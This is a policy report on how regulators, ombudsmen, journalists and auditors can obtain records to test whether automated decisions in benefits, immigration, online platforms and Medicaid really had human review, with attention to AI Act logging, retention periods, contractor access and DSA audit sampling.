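Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data-protection regulator can order an organisation or its contractor to hand over any information the regulator needs. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets the ICO require people to attend an interview if it suspects a breach. These powers cover only data-protection questions, which include whether a decision had meaningful human involvement.

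Many ombudsmen act on complaints, though some can also start an inquiry themselves. Most can recommend changes but not order them. A court can order changes and check witnesses' answers against the logs, as the Michigan court did, but somebody has to sue first, and the case may take years.

Journalists and campaigners have the weakest powers to obtain records. They can request existing documents, as EFF did for WISeR, but agencies normally withhold other people's case files. In Britain and the EU, applicants can ask for their own files under data-protection law and pass them on. One file could disprove a claim that people review every refusal, but an auditor couldn't estimate the review rate from volunteers' files.

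In July 2026 the European Union gave its AI Office detailed powers over a limited class of AI systems, such as those whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. The office's inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, ask staff for explanations, and record their answers. The office can order a company to keep data, and it must publish its decisions on breaches. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents that organisations keep under the AI Act. They ask the national regulator that enforces the Act, which can request the documents from the agency.

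### The Home Office's sham-marriage tool

The Public Law Project (PLP), a British legal charity, spent years finding out how the Home Office looks for sham marriages. The Home Office uses software to sort marriage and civil-partnership referrals, and a "red" result can lead to an investigation. Legal Action Group, a legal publisher and charity, describes PLP's attempts to learn whether a person checks red results before an investigation begins.

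PLP obtained an equality impact assessment through several freedom of information requests made between 2020 and 2022. The assessment showed that the tool used eight criteria, but the Home Office disclosed only two of them, the couple's age difference and their shared travel arrangements. The assessment also seemed to show that staff did not manually review every red referral before an investigation.

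PLP asked the Home Office to reconsider its response to a February 2021 request and waited nearly eight months for an answer. It then learned that the tool was a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The Home Office answered the last request by October 2022.

In early 2023 PLP wrote to the Home Office again, in the formal correspondence that precedes a lawsuit. The Home Office replied that manual review had been mandatory for every red referral since "at least the end of 2021". PLP's information about human review had therefore been out of date for more than a year. The number of criteria had also fallen from eight to six, and nobody had told PLP when or why.

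An auditor should treat this reply as a claim of human review, because it gives no evidence that the reviews took place. It does give a date from which to test red referrals, but the words "at least" leave the start of the rule uncertain. The auditor should therefore ask for the dated instruction to staff and examine earlier referrals separately, since some couples may have been investigated before the rule without an official considering their case first.

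The Home Office might reasonably withhold criteria that would help people evade detection. But it could have disclosed when manual review became mandatory without revealing those criteria.

### Which records must exist?

Even an auditor with strong powers can't obtain a log that nobody created. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs are meant to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, according to *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The article doesn't require a benefits system's log to include the caseworker's name, the documents she opened or her reasons.

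The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, for which the logs must include at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database against which the system checked the data
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

An auditor could use the names to find and interview those people. The article doesn't require a record of how long they looked at the match or whether one could see the other's answer.

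Police who search recorded images with such a system must also document each use in the police file. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must show this record on request to the regulator that enforces the Act and to the national data-protection authority, but may leave out sensitive operational data. More generally, agencies that use high-risk AI must cooperate with the authorities that enforce the Act. This duty doesn't give journalists access to records, and an audit office would normally have to use its own powers to obtain them.

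None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. Under the European Union's July regulation, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits and biometrics. The logging duties for AI in certain regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. An unchanged benefits system could therefore run without the logs required of new systems for more than two and a half years after December 2027.

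In Britain, the ICO expects organisations to record more about the human reviewer than the AI Act requires. They should log overrides and the reasons for them, what reviewers did to challenge the system, and what reviewers considered in reaching the final decision. Such a log would help an auditor distinguish a reviewer who weighed the evidence and agreed with the system from one who only clicked to approve. The statute does not list these items, so an agency that keeps different records has not necessarily broken the law.

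### When logs expire before the audit

Under the AI Act, an agency must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Data-protection law may require the agency to delete some of them sooner.

Suppose the fictional agency is in the EU and deletes each log after exactly six months. The national audit office asks on 15 January 2029 for the logs of all 480,000 refusals from 2028. The agency has already deleted those from before 15 July, which cover 196 of the year's 366 days. That leaves about 257,000 refusals, or 54%, without a log.

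Individual complaints can also take longer than the six months for which logs must be kept at a minimum. A woman whom the agency refuses in January might appeal in February, lose in June and reach the ombudsman in August, when the log of the original decision may already have been deleted. PLP's wait of nearly eight months for one answer would also have exceeded the minimum. The AI Office has five years to act on a breach within its remit, ten times the minimum retention period.

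Agencies can reasonably object that keeping every log for years would be expensive and would expose more personal data to theft or misuse. As a compromise, an outside auditor could draw a random sample of 299 refusals after each month ends and require the agency to preserve their complete logs for three years. This would cover 3,588 cases a year, less than 1% of the total. The agency would also have to preserve a basic list of all refusals, so that the auditor could test whether the sample was drawn from all of them.

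An auditor who has no such arrangement should send a preservation request before negotiating the details of the audit. The request should name the systems, dates and types of log, because an agency might otherwise keep the final decisions and delete the record of who opened the files.

### Getting records from contractors

The AI Act requires agencies to keep logs only if the logs are under their control. If a company runs the software on its own servers, the agency may have the final recommendation but not the record of what caseworkers saw on screen. The Act separately requires the company to keep the logs it controls, but that doesn't give every auditor a right to read them.

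The agency can secure access before it signs the contract. Brand and colleagues list technical documentation, access to the supplier's data sets and monitoring after deployment among the matters that public buyers need to settle. For an audit of human review, the contract should also:

- let named outside auditors copy the logs and interview the company's staff
- require the company to keep the logs until the audit ends
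- put the same duties on subcontractors
- require the company to hand over the logs in a readable format when the contract ends
- say who pays for extracting them

If the company also supplies the reviewers, the agency has to monitor them as well as the software. The ICO expects organisations that outsource human review to check that the reviews happen at the right stages and as directed. An agency that receives only a monthly total of completed reviews can't make those checks.

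An auditor can usually test a claim of human review without the model's source code. The times at which a clinician opened a file, for example, reveal little about how the model works. A company has a stronger case for objecting that records contain trade secrets if the auditor asks for the code or the exact weights in a fraud score. To protect those secrets, the auditor can inspect any sensitive settings on the company's premises and publish only the findings.

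Personal data is a stronger reason for caution because case files may contain diagnoses, bank statements or reports of violence. But auditors can't judge a medical review without reading the medical evidence, so it can't all be removed. It is better for them to read the files in a secure system and copy only the details that support their findings. They also need to take care with published figures, since a table showing one unreviewed refusal in a small village could identify the applicant.

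### How auditors check online platforms

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) concern private platforms, such as social networks and app stores, rather than public services. They cover Article 20(6), which requires platforms to decide users' complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) explains that software may still make the first decision, such as removing a post. Human involvement at the complaint stage is therefore closer to an appeal than to a review event.

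The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires providers of very large platforms and search engines to give auditors access to relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. Each provider contracts its own auditor, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), and Google (2025) notes that the provider also pays. Nineteen providers published their first audit reports at the end of 2024.

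X (2025) published a report by the accounting firm BDO covering August 2024 to June 2025. To test compliance with Article 20(6), BDO made inquiries at X and inspected items from X's complaint-handling system. BDO found that qualified staff had made every decision it inspected, and its conclusion was "Positive".

Readers of the public version can't tell how many records BDO inspected, or whether those records contained evidence of a review or only a name in a field. If BDO drew five decisions at random and found no fault, it could rule out only a failure rate above about 45%, with 95% confidence. With 299 decisions, it could rule out a rate above about 1%. BDO also applied no materiality threshold, the failure rate above which the platform would fail the test.

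Apple's *Independent Audit on the App Store* (2025) describes how auditors sampled notices and complaints from users and checked the logs for an automated sorting stage, a manual stage and a dated outcome. These logs are better evidence than a policy, but an entry for the manual stage doesn't show what the person read. The auditors reached a positive conclusion on whether Apple processed notices diligently, as required by a separate rule from Article 20(6). They would have treated an error rate above 5% as material. The report's entries refer to an appendix for the sample size.

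The auditors of Google Play used a method that public auditors could copy. To test whether Google handled complaints promptly, they checked the recorded times for all complaints, then sampled some to see whether the records were accurate. More than 80% met the limit of ten business days, and the auditors reached a positive conclusion. But Google had set the 80% benchmark itself, and it could miss the limit on up to a fifth of complaints and still pass. The audit entries refer to an appendix for the sampling method.

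Auditors paid by a platform sometimes report its failures. Apple's auditors gave a negative conclusion because, for three months in late 2024, the company didn't send confirmations to people who reported illegal content. Google's auditors also gave a negative conclusion because the company made late decisions on app complaints in June 2024. Both companies had started to fix these problems during the audit period, so the findings don't show that the auditors would uncover something a platform wanted to hide.

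HateAid (2025), a German group that supports victims of online abuse, reports that highly uniform processing times on TikTok and X suggest large-scale automated decisions, which the platforms do not label as automated. The finding doesn't refute BDO's conclusion, since the DSA allows automated first decisions and a platform could send its staff's decisions at fixed intervals. BDO doesn't say in its public entry whether it examined processing times, which could help settle the matter.

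### Who should check Medicaid's reviewers?

Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, often pays private insurers to manage patients' care. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) proposes outside scrutiny of the AI these insurers use to approve treatment, score patients' risk and look for fraud. Its two main reforms are impact statements that involve the community and "Nursing-Led AI Audit Brigades". It also calls for clearer explanations, better appeals and contractual limits on how companies reuse patients' data.

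The plan would use existing powers, so Congress would not have to pass a law. CMS could issue guidance, federal civil-rights officials could enforce existing rules, and states could add conditions to their contracts with insurers. The contracts are the most useful to an auditor because they can require access to logs and staff. But each state would have to negotiate its own terms, and a later administration could withdraw the guidance.

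Nurses are well placed to judge whether someone could have read a medical file in the recorded time, and to carry out blind re-reviews. They would need help from people who can test whether logs are complete and unaltered.

Checking the basic claim needn't be expensive. If a nurse takes 20 minutes per file, checking a sample of 299 refusals would take about 100 hours. A state with ten insurers would need about 1,000 hours a year, or $100,000 at $100 an hour, plus the cost of extracting the logs. Checking only 59 refusals from each insurer would take about 200 hours, but would probably miss an insurer that failed to review 1% of its refusals. Planted cases and blind re-reviews would cost more.

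Finding an independent auditor may be harder than finding an inexpensive one. An insurer that hires its own auditor can choose one who asks few questions. A state also has a conflict of interest, because it may save money when insurers refuse to approve treatment. Nurses could have one too if they work for an insurer, or for a hospital that earns more when insurers approve treatment.

A state could reduce these conflicts by charging every insurer a fee and letting its auditor general choose the reviewers, select the cases and publish the results. The insurers would still pay for the audit, but they couldn't dismiss an auditor who found that nobody had read the files. Nurses shouldn't review decisions that affect their own employer.
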